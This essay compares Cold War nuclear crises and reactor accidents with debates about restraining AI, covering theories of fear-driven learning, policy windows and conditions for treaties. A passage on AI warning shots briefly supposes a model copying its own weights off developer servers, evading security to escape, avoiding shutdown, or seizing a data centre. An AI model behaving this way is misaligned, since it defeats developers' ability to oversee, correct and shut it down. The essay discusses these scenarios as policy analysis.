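# Nuclear crises and accidents that led to restraint, and what they imply for AI

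## The nuclear events and why they are cited in debates about AI

People debating how to control artificial intelligence (AI) often cite three frightening Cold War events after which governments or societies limited nuclear technology. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The other two events were reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. People who expect AI to become dangerous cite these events when they ask what would move governments to act, while those who fear losing the benefits of AI usually cite them to argue against limits.

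A crisis here means a confrontation between states in which leaders see a real chance of war. An accident is an unintended failure of a technology that harms people or nearly does. The Cuban missile crisis was dangerous mostly because of what leaders and commanders might decide to do. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were accidents in which machines and their operators failed, and no government was threatening another. All three events were followed by restraint, which means a deliberate limit on building, testing, deploying or using a technology, by agreement, law or choice.

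### Cuba, October 1962

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, to place nuclear missiles on the island. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the purpose was to deter an American invasion, since the United States had backed a failed attempt to overthrow Castro at the Bay of Pigs. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives a different but compatible motive, which was to improve the Soviet position in the nuclear balance. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites under construction, 90 miles off the Florida coast. Missiles fired from them could reach most of the continental United States, and Soviet officials had repeatedly denied installing any, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of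 John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*.

The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the confrontation to 16–28 October. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued for an air strike followed by an invasion. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. He announced it on 22 October and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally presupposes a state of war. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the missile sites continued, and American forces moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step below nuclear war.

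The worst day was 27 October, which Dickinson College's course notes call "Black Saturday". The evening before, Khrushchev had sent a long, emotional letter suggesting that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday a second, tougher letter arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and Kennedy and his advisers prepared to attack within days. They did not know how many nuclear weapons the Soviet forces on the island already had. Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear-tipped torpedoes, and Brookings judges that an air strike could easily have led their commanders, or Soviet troops in Cuba, to escalate.

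That night Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. He publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed under United Nations supervision. His brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey soon but could not be part of a public deal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next morning. Because the assurance about the Jupiters was secret, the bargain looked more one-sided to the public at the time than it was. The Jupiters were gone by the end of April 1963.

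In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communication link between Washington and Moscow. That year they and Britain also signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning with a fault in an ordinary part of the plant. Pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open while the control room instruments indicated that it had shut.

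Cooling water was now escaping as steam, and the operators did not know it. No gauge showed whether water covered the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel, so they relied on the water level in a neighbouring vessel. Because that level looked high enough, they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated and partly melted.

Very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The NRC reports no detectable health effects among workers or the public. The clearest harm to health was acute but short-lived distress among people living nearby.

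That distress had much to do with confusion about how serious the accident was. On 30 March, two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, announced what Walker's history *Three Mile Island* calls an "advisory evacuation", meaning people could choose whether to leave. Press reports that day and the next conflicted over whether the federal regulator, the NRC, had ordered an evacuation. The NRC later attributed this mainly to reporters drawing on many sources while knowledge of the accident was changing fast.

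The NRC tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning. No new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades, although utilities had already cancelled many planned plants before the accident.

### Chernobyl, 26 April 1986

An explosion and fires at the Chernobyl plant caused the largest uncontrolled radioactive release in the history of the civil nuclear industry, according to *1986-2016* (2016), an update from the World Health Organization (WHO). The reactor had no containment building, the gas-tight shell that enclosed the one at Three Mile Island. According to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), major releases lasted ten days and contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, with the heaviest fallout where it was raining as the cloud passed.

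The Soviet authorities at first hid the details. The outside world learned of the accident when radiation sensors at a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the cloud, Gale recalls in *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026). Gale, a doctor who went to Moscow to treat the injured, counts 32 early deaths, three from the explosion and 29 from acute radiation sickness. By mid-2005 scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the accident, almost all of them among rescue workers. The UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) gives more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer by 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents, 15 of them fatal by then. A substantial portion of the cases were due to drinking contaminated milk.

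These are counts. The much larger numbers in circulation are predictions, and they run from 6,000 to nearly a million, as Mooney, in *How Many People Died (or Will Die) From Chernobyl?*, notes. Most rest on the same multiplication:

predicted deaths = number of people × average dose × risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose

Much of the spread comes from the first term. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, compared three predictions in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv); one mSv equals 100 millirem.

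| People counted | Number | Average dose (mSv) | Predicted cancer deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 | 4,000 |
| The same groups plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 | 9,000 |
| Population of Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 | 16,000 |

The figure of 4,000, which the WHO publicised in 2005, and the figure of 16,000 do not contradict each other, because they cover different populations. The estimate in the last row is also the least certain, with an uncertainty interval from 6,700 to 38,000. It adds up very small risks over a very large number of people. The average European received about 20 mSv from natural sources over the same twenty years, forty times the dose from Chernobyl.

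The second source of disagreement is whether such small doses cause any cancer. IARC used the linear no-threshold model, in which risk is proportional to dose and even the smallest dose carries some risk. The United Nations committee on radiation effects, UNSCEAR, declined to project deaths at low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties". Others use the same model as IARC but with larger inputs. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll* explains an estimate of 40,000 deaths by multiplying a total dose of 400,000 person-sieverts (the doses of everyone exposed, added together) by a 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. IARC's rounded figures for Europe imply about 285,000 person-sieverts and a risk nearer 6%, which is enough to account for the gap between the two estimates. Greenpeace predicted 93,000 deaths, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

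Future counts are unlikely to show which estimate is right. Gale points out that about 40% of people develop cancer anyway, and IARC thought national cancer statistics were unlikely ever to reveal the extra cases from Chernobyl. Anyone who weighs the accident's harm against the cost of the response therefore has to choose an estimate, and that choice can largely determine the answer.

After Chernobyl, European opinion turned sharply against nuclear power. Italy closed all its reactors after a referendum, and the Soviet Union slowed its reactor building programme. States also adopted two treaties on notification and assistance in nuclear accidents.

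### Two kinds of restraint

People debating AI sometimes confuse the limits that followed the Cuban missile crisis with those that followed the reactor accidents.

Rival states accept limits on weapons only if each believes that the other will keep them too. No authority stands above the two of them to enforce the bargain. Much therefore depends on verification, the means by which each side checks on the other, and the usual fear is that one party will cheat or walk away. (The hotline is a marginal case. A communication link limits no weapon by itself, though it may make leaders less likely to use one in error.)

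When a society limits an industry, its government can order a company to stop without a foreign rival's consent. Voters, regulators, courts, insurers and investors also have some influence over the outcome. Cheating is less of a worry than it is between rival countries, because inspectors can enter the plants. The larger worry is that the limit will do more harm than good, or will stay in place after there is no longer a good reason for it.

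The responses to nuclear accidents involved both states and industry. After Chernobyl, states signed treaties on nuclear accidents, and after Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. AI mixes the two more thoroughly, because private companies in rival countries build the most capable systems. A government that slows its own companies has to consider what the other country's companies will do in the meantime.

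### How the precedents appear in arguments about AI

Writers on AI usually cite the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis as an example to follow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes the 1963 hotline as a model for a channel between Washington and Beijing, and argues that the two countries should not wait for an AI equivalent of the missile crisis before building one. A newspaper column, *Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI*, describes a concerted effort after the crisis to pull the world back from nuclear war, and calls the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that effort's great success. *The Scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a less comfortable lesson from the crisis itself. It predicts that when an American president becomes serious about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the moment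 will resemble the tense, confused thirteen days of the crisis much more than a patient treaty negotiation.

Mazarr proposes mutual restraint between the United States and China as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

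Writers more often cite the reactor accidents as a warning. The warning can be addressed to the AI industry itself, which could see a useful technology abandoned after a single accident. Futurism, drawing on reporting by *The Economist*, describes AI leaders as worried that their technology will be implicated in an event like Chernobyl. It also quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who compares the risk to the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, after which airships were "a dead technology".

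Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning*. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should imitate the nuclear industry's self-regulation before an incident causes large-scale harm.

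Russell's executive was describing a warning shot, which in AI debates means an event short of global catastrophe that makes larger future dangers believable. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records a stricter definition, under which only a global catastrophe qualifies, and notes that many people use the term loosely for any event that raises concern. Neither reactor accident would meet the strict definition, but both fit the looser one, even though Three Mile Island did almost no physical harm. That accident still changed the nuclear industry.

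A warning shot is useful only if people respond to it well, and they can respond badly in two ways. One is escalation, which adds weapons, speed or risk; the air strike that the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1962 would have been an example. The other is overshoot, which is restraint that does more harm than it prevents or that outlasts the reason for it. The resettlement around Chernobyl was partly overshoot. Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people out of the worst area at once, but the WHO found that later relocations did little to reduce exposure, and that the roughly 350,000 people moved in all found it deeply traumatic.

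How far this history can guide AI policy depends on three questions. Did the Cuban crisis and the reactor accidents cause the restraint that followed, or would it have happened anyway? When do crises lead to escalation instead? Can restraint become lasting stagnation?

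## The view that near-disasters teach restraint

People who hold this view point to how long nuclear restraint took. Governments had known since August 1945 what a nuclear bomb does to a city. In 1946 the United States proposed that the United Nations control nuclear energy, but the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to accept a permanent second place. EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* dates the first arms control agreement to 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders who accepted limits in 1963 were mostly the same people who had failed to agree on any in 1961, and they understood the weapons about as well as before. On this view, they accepted limits because they had spent thirteen days close to using those weapons.

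Similar reasoning applies to the public. Italian voters turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, although the accident had not made Italy's reactors more dangerous and voters could already have found out that a reactor can fail badly. On this view, explanation alone rarely persuades people to give up something useful or to trust a rival, but fear sometimes does, and a near miss can cause that fear without a catastrophe. People can hold this view without welcoming disasters.

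### Nye on what governments learn

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) gave a broader, academic version of the idea. He argued that Cold War scholars, who mostly explained relations between Washington and Moscow by the balance of power alone, should also look at what the two governments had learned about nuclear weapons and at the regimes that had grown up between them. A regime here is a set of rules and expectations that states follow in some area although nobody can force them to. No single regime governed the whole rivalry, but Nye thought regimes constrained parts of it.

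Learning in this sense means gaining new knowledge, by study or experience, and Nye divides it into two kinds. In simple learning, a government finds a better means to a goal it already has. In complex learning, it recognises that its goals conflict and reorders its priorities. Suppose an air force discovers that a technician could arm a bomb without orders. Fitting a lock is simple learning. If the government also concludes that it should help its enemy fit locks, that is complex learning, because it now cares more about preventing an accidental war than about keeping its lock designs secret. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, compares Nye's distinction to one from management theory, between organisations that only correct their errors and those that also question the aims behind them.

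Nye looked for learning in five areas:

- how destructive the weapons are
- how to control them, so that nobody fires one by accident or without authority
- how to stop them spreading to other countries
- how to keep one side's build-up from provoking the other's
- what forces a country needs in order to deter an attack

He found that the degree of learning varied across the five areas, and that learning and regimes affected each other. Shared knowledge makes it easier to agree on rules, and officials who meet to run an agreement learn more about how the other side thinks.

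Learning in this sense does not always lead to restraint. In one of Nye's examples, the US Air Force decided that keeping missile trains in garrison might be safe enough after it saw the Soviet Union doing so with its new SS-24 missile. Learning from a rival made a new weapon easier to deploy. Another example shows how unevenly a government learns. In 1965, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet general wrote that there was no more dangerous illusion than the idea of nuclear war as an instrument of politics. A lieutenant colonel in the same army warned that ruling out victory in advance would breed fatalism.

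Nye does not single out fear in his account of how governments learn. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), he writes that they learn slowly, from knowledge and study as well as from experience. His 1987 article also quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that caution about using nuclear weapons came more from American officials' moral and public-relations concerns than from fear of escalation. Showing that near-disasters in particular cause restraint requires a more specific theory.

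### Cohen on fear

Michael D. Cohen, a political scientist at the Australian National University, argues in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) that countries with new nuclear weapons often become more aggressive, and that their leaders then grow more moderate as they discover how dangerous nuclear threats are. This two-stage theory mainly concerns leaders who want to change the borders or arrangements around them.

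The first stage explains the aggression through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Cohen developed the theory in his 2012 thesis, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, which describes three resulting errors. Leaders assume that because nuclear weapons can destroy so much, they can also extract large concessions. When a rival gives way after a threat, leaders credit the threat. And because they remember their own threats more vividly than anything else that was going on, they overestimate the chance that the next one will work.

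In the second stage, the leader pushes too far and causes a crisis. If he then expects nuclear war within hours or days, the fear makes him more cautious afterwards. He thinks threats are more likely to lead to accidental war, so he makes fewer of them, and he takes fewer risks even in unrelated parts of foreign policy. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that only fear this strong has that effect, and that no amount of reading about past crises or knowledge of how a nuclear war might start can replace it.

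On this view, a near-disaster teaches a leader restraint only if he believes he has some control over whether war comes. Fear has little effect on people who think they can do nothing about its source, or who think they control it completely. Cohen bases this on laboratory experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, of snakes or of the September 11 attacks, took less risk in later choices. He assumes, plausibly, that the effect is much stronger in a leader facing nuclear war than in a student looking at a picture of a snake, but the experiments cannot show this.

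Cohen's main case is Khrushchev. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet leader made a nuclear threat that was pure bluff, and according to his son he came to believe that merely mentioning nuclear missiles had a powerful effect. From 1959 he had missiles that could reliably reach the United States. He kept pressing through two crises over Berlin without, in Cohen's reading, ever expecting imminent nuclear war. After Kennedy imposed the quarantine in October 1962, Khrushchev told his colleagues that "we started out and then got afraid", and that December he said it would have been insane not to be scared. Afterwards he did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, put up with a situation in West Berlin that he had called intolerable, and made concessions in the test ban talks.

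Pakistan took longer to reach the same point. It had nuclear weapons by about 1990, and over the next decade it increased its support for the insurgency in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Deaths there rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. Pakistan also fought India in the Kargil War of 1999. In May 2002, with both armies mobilised, insurgents killed 30 civilians at a military camp in Jammu, and India threatened to invade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, responded with missile tests and nuclear threats. By the end of the month he "hardly slept" and feared imminent nuclear war. He then turned to secret diplomacy with India, and violence in Kashmir fell substantially.

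Cohen examines Mao Zedong more briefly. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on a disputed border island in March 1969, Mao came to expect a Soviet nuclear strike. That October, China's leaders left Beijing. The army put its missiles on their highest alert because a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might have been cover for an attack. China did not use force against Soviet positions again. The book also has short studies of Kennedy, Richard Nixon and the Indian prime minister Atal Vajpayee.

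Cohen argues that fear explains these reversals better than two explanations in which leaders reason more coolly, according to Kang's review of the book, also titled *When Proliferation Causes Peace*. In the first, leaders study earlier nuclear powers and behave cautiously from the start, which cannot explain why Khrushchev or Musharraf made threats. In the second, leaders make threats to show resolve and stop when the opponent responds with an action it would not take if it were bluffing, but Cohen finds that they often carried on after such a response. He also rejects the simplest alternative, that stronger defences stopped them, because Kennedy could not prevent Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum over Berlin.

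The evidence is good for Khrushchev, who talked about his fear at the time. It is weaker for Musharraf. Cohen interviewed him but inferred his fear partly from Pakistani newspapers. They covered the crisis about eight times as heavily in the last week of May 2002 as they had covered the attack on India's parliament the previous December, but coverage measures public attention more than a president's state of mind. The United States was also pressing Musharraf to rein in the militants then. Cohen concedes that the effects of fear and American pressure are hard to separate, though he points out that Pakistan handed no militants over to India and later released many of those it had arrested.

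Kang adds that few states have ever had nuclear weapons, and that the book does not explain how an opponent's moves come to frighten a leader, a process that involves intelligence services, the press and allies. The evidence also has a selection problem, because every nuclear crisis available for study ended without nuclear war. If fear sometimes makes leaders strike first, those cases would be missing from the record.

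### The objection that leaders learn that threats work

The main objection to this view is that a leader can learn the opposite lesson from a crisis. If he made a threat, the other side gave way, and there was no war, he may see no reason not to do it again.

Cohen accepts this objection and builds it into the theory. He argues that nuclear weapons are dangerous when leaders learn that they can safely use them to make threats, as Khrushchev did from Suez. On his account, this lesson does not last, because a leader who keeps making threats will eventually frighten himself. Khrushchev did so over Cuba, and Cohen argues that the weapons are safe once leaders learn that such threats are dangerous.

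If this reply is right, most crises do not teach restraint, and some encourage the next one. The two Berlin crises were serious, yet they left Khrushchev willing to put missiles in Cuba. Whether a leader learns restraint depends on how close to war he believes he has come, and nobody can arrange that experience safely. Cohen himself warns the United States against trying it on Iran. A leader who thought his regime was about to fall would feel he had little control left, and would then be most likely to use nuclear weapons.

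The lesson may also fail to pass from one leader to the next. *Nuclear Learning*, a UCLA doctoral dissertation, finds that American leaders learned that nuclear weapons were too destructive to use, but many still believed in nuclear threats. Dwight Eisenhower and Nixon were more willing to make such threats, even against weak states, than Lyndon Johnson, who mostly avoided them. This is consistent with Cohen's theory, since Eisenhower left office before the missile crisis and Nixon held no office during it, while Johnson, as vice president, sat in on Kennedy's meetings. But it counts against Cohen's expectation that successors will usually have experienced the fear themselves. Someone who knew only the public terms of the Cuban settlement could reasonably have concluded that firmness had won, and some crises did lead to build-ups instead of limits.

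Levy argues more generally that lessons drawn from experience often influence policy far more than the evidence for them justifies. A frightening event can therefore change policy even if the lesson people draw from it is wrong. In 1807, for example, the British seized the fleet of neutral Denmark at Copenhagen, and the memory affected German decisions for a century.

### Warning shots in AI

A warning shot was originally one that a warship fired across another vessel's bow to show what would follow if it did not stop. Writers on AI safety use the phrase for incidents that nobody intends as a warning. In an argument that closely resembles the nuclear one, they say that governments will not accept serious limits until something makes the danger concrete. Predictions that AI will escape human control concern a catastrophe that has not happened, and few officials can check the technical reasoning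 behind them. The costs of slowing down, by contrast, are immediate and fall on particular companies. The AI executive who told Stuart Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case was reasoning this way.

One proposed standard for such an event is that it leaves more than half of policy-makers wanting to stop AI development. Developers catching an AI model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers outside their control might meet it. So might a model getting around security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape would explain. Either would show that the model was highly capable and was pursuing aims its developers had not given it. Lesser incidents are easier to explain away. A model that sometimes writes insecure code may just be making mistakes, and one that discusses escape plans when a user prompts it to may be role-playing.

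Some evidence suggests that a test result in which nobody is hurt would persuade sceptics of AI risk more than a disaster would. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that to 1% if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% if a series of escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

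These are calm predictions about hypothetical events, and if Cohen is right about fear, people are poor judges of how they would react to real ones. An official could also support limits on AI after a disaster without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Even so, the numbers count against the expectation that a large enough accident would settle the argument.

A near-disaster would also have to be alarming enough to persuade people and early enough for them to act, and there may not be one that is both. One researcher, asked what would be convincing, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. By then it might be too late. Khrushchev could order his missiles home once he was frightened, but a developer may have no way to recall a model that has spread to other people's computers.

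Cohen's mechanism also applies only partly to AI. It works on leaders who themselves ran the risk and felt the danger. A president who reads a report about a model escaping from a company's computers has only the second-hand knowledge that Cohen thinks is too weak. A president who also believes that a rival country will build the same system anyway lacks the sense of control that makes fear useful. And people who are frightened by an incident may replace one unsound reassurance with another, such as a new safety technique, without concluding that development should stop.

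Some people therefore propose staging demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour under controlled conditions rather than waiting for a near-disaster. There would be different versions for politicians, military officers and the public, and each audience would say in advance what result would convince it that action was needed. An earlier proposal in research on organisations was to learn from deliberate small failures. Levy thought that this suited managers better than statesmen facing threats to national security.

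## The view that preparation matters more than the crisis

Fear may make a government willing to act, but the government still has to know what to do. Some people who study disasters therefore argue that a crisis brings useful restraint only where institutions, workable solutions and willing politicians are already in place. Elsewhere, people are alarmed for a few weeks and then turn to other things. If that is right, waiting for a disaster is a poor plan even for someone certain that one will come, because the preparation takes years and the alarm does not last that long.

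### Kingdon's three streams

The position usually rests on a model by John Kingdon, an American political scientist who wanted to explain why the US government takes up some issues and neglects others. Kingdon described three streams, each of which moves largely on its own:

- **Problems.** A shocking statistic, a dramatic event or an obvious failure of policy makes some condition impossible to ignore.
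- **Policies.** Experts work on proposals, often for years, until some of them look feasible and affordable.
- **Politics.** The public mood shifts, new leaders take office, or interest groups change sides.

Large change becomes possible when all three streams come together, in a short period called a policy window. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon calls the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They have a proposal ready and use the window to persuade decision-makers that it addresses the problem everyone is worried about. A disaster draws attention to a problem and may shift the public mood, but it can't be expected to produce a proposal.

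The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 shows that this pattern can occur without a disaster. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and politicians who had ignored AI began to ask about it. The European Union amended the AI Act it had already drafted, several countries set up AI safety institutes, and thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks. Much less happened between countries. No one had a draft treaty comparable to the EU's draft law, and the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park the next year produced only a non-binding declaration.

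Kingdon's model is easier to apply after a crisis than before it. If a new policy followed, the streams must have met, and if none did, one of the streams must have been missing. Learning more from the model requires comparing crises that had different results, and the nuclear accidents are good cases to compare.

### Why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not

Less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, called for two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and agreed both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after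 the accident. The notification treaty came into force a month later and the assistance treaty the following February, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others at once if an accident may send enough radioactive material across a border to affect their safety. The warning must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country must then supply the information its neighbours need to protect themselves, such as what the release contains and the weather forecast. The Convention on Assistance lets a country in trouble ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA. That member must answer promptly but may refuse. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send.

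This was fast partly because the agency had already published guidelines on mutual emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985, and the board told the experts to take both into account. The Soviet Union was also already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its rivals. Other bodies would have struggled, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) excluded the Soviet Union, any great power could veto action in the UN Security Council, and the General Assembly had no nuclear expertise. States took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and 14 months to negotiate the treaty banning landmines, even though its sponsors were trying to move quickly. Both agreements were more complicated, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the IAEA's speed.

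It also helped that the two conventions required little of states. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and states can opt out of binding arbitration. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in *Nuclear Power Safety* that neither treaty deals with how operators run reactors or prevent accidents. A country could keep running a reactor like the one at Chernobyl as long as it agreed to report accidents. The experts finished their drafts ten days before the Soviet government disclosed the full extent of the damage, because they didn't need to know why the reactor had exploded to write rules for warning neighbouring countries.

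After the Three Mile Island accident seven years earlier, France and the Netherlands had sent observers, German opponents of nuclear power had demonstrated, and the State Department had passed the NRC's reports to many other governments. The IAEA reviewed its safety standards, which stayed voluntary, and in 1982 it began sending teams to inspect plants at the invitation of the host country. But no government pressed for a treaty, because the accident had harmed no other country and the United States could correct the failings by changing its own rules. Chernobyl showed that nothing obliged a state to tell its neighbours about a radioactive cloud heading towards them, a gap that no country could fill alone.

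The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale of nuclear events. Yet it led only to a non-binding action plan, even though the IAEA had more experience by then and everyone knew which plant had failed. One likely reason is that the treaties that were easiest to agree on already existed. The next step would have been binding rules on how countries design and run their reactors, which governments are much less willing to accept than a duty to notify other countries of an accident.

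### Five conditions for an international agreement

Adding two cases from outside the nuclear field, the hole in the ozone layer and the Covid-19 pandemic, suggests five conditions under which a warning shot is likely to produce an agreement between countries:

1. A body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
2. The cause of the event is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
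4. The main governments have reasons to cooperate that outweigh their rivalry.
5. Somebody has a technical or political solution ready to use.

The four main cases compare roughly like this:

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing body | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear cause | yes | yes | mostly | no |
| Harm across borders | no | yes | yes | yes |
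| Governments aligned | no | yes | yes | no |
| Solution ready | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Result | no treaty | two treaties in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | weak treaty after more than three years |

The ozone case is the best example of preparation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that widely used industrial chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry held off regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists' measurements revealed a hole in the layer over Antarctica, a shock that involved no loss of life. By then the UN's environment programme had a negotiating framework. The chemical company DuPont, which had opposed regulation, saw that it could profit from substitutes. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, found the science convincing and helped persuade a government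 that disliked regulation to support a strong treaty. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which the world has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

Covid-19 was a much larger shock but led to a poorer result. The World Health Organization had existed for decades, and governments had had warnings from SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014. But they disagreed bitterly about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens first. The treaty that followed in 2025 has no direct means of enforcement, leaves open questions about sharing pathogens, and does not include the United States.

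The sample is too small to settle much. The cases are well documented and often cited in debates about AI, which makes them a sensible place to start but not a random selection. There are five conditions and only four main cases, and the conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. The conditions also overlap, because a harm that crosses borders gives governments a reason to cooperate. Three Mile Island lacked three conditions while Chernobyl had all five, so comparing them cannot show which condition made the difference. Fukushima apparently met most of the conditions but did not produce a treaty. The list is best used to spot obstacles, since it cannot predict what the next disaster will lead to.

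### What happens to plans without a shock

The same history also supports the reply that prepared plans mostly sit unused until something goes wrong. The IAEA had offered countries model agreements for emergency assistance since 1967, but by 1986 it had joined only one such agreement with its members, a Nordic one from 1963. Yet in 1982, according to GAO, 44 of 56 countries told the agency that they might not cope with a major radiation accident alone.

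*Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, written by three IAEA officials, Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, explained the reluctance in the autumn of 1986. It describes a common attitude that guidance is good to have but nobody will ever really need it, so it ends up on dusty library shelves. About a dozen European countries did use some of it, signing agreements with their neighbours between 1977 and 1982. But states accepted a general, binding duty to warn only after the Soviet Union had failed to warn anyone, which GAO counts among the reasons they agreed.

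The test ban followed a similar course. Diplomats had been drafting one for years before the Cuban missile crisis. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, gives a more recent example. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too early to make heritable changes to human embryos, but China made doing so a crime only after a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

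A shock can lead to reform with almost no preparation. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that halted roughly a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency was watching for such programs and nobody had a plan, but the US Defense Department responded by creating the first computer emergency response team. This is only a partial counterexample, because it was a modest step by one government and the five conditions concern agreements between countries.

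An accident that produces no treaty can still lead to preparations that help after the next one. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up a policing body that compared plants and pressed the weaker ones to improve. Operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The IAEA's own guidelines may also have come out of Three Mile Island. *The IAEA Emergency Response System* credits the accident with prompting them, although the agency had been working on the idea since the 1960s. Judging by the nuclear evidence, preparation mostly determined how quickly governments acted and what they agreed, but it took an accident to make them act.

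### Relying on a warning shot in AI

AI does badly on the five conditions. No existing body has both the technical knowledge and the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986. Physicists could trace fallout to a particular reactor, but if an AI system brought down a financial market, investigators would have to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the company that deployed it, or someone who had tampered with it.

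Some people who want AI development halted have tried to work out which disasters would lead to a halt. They set eight tests. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough to leave time for a response. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, and must react by wanting less AI and not more. And someone must have a policy ready. Few of the usual candidates do well:

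- **A pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help** would certainly shock people. But scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and a virus carries no sign that its maker used a chatbot. Governments would also want AI to help find a cure.
- **AI in weapons** has spread gradually. The US military's Maven system, which sifts footage from sensors and helps to pick targets, has grown to about 80,000 users without causing a public alarm. Armies that see such systems work tend to want more of them.
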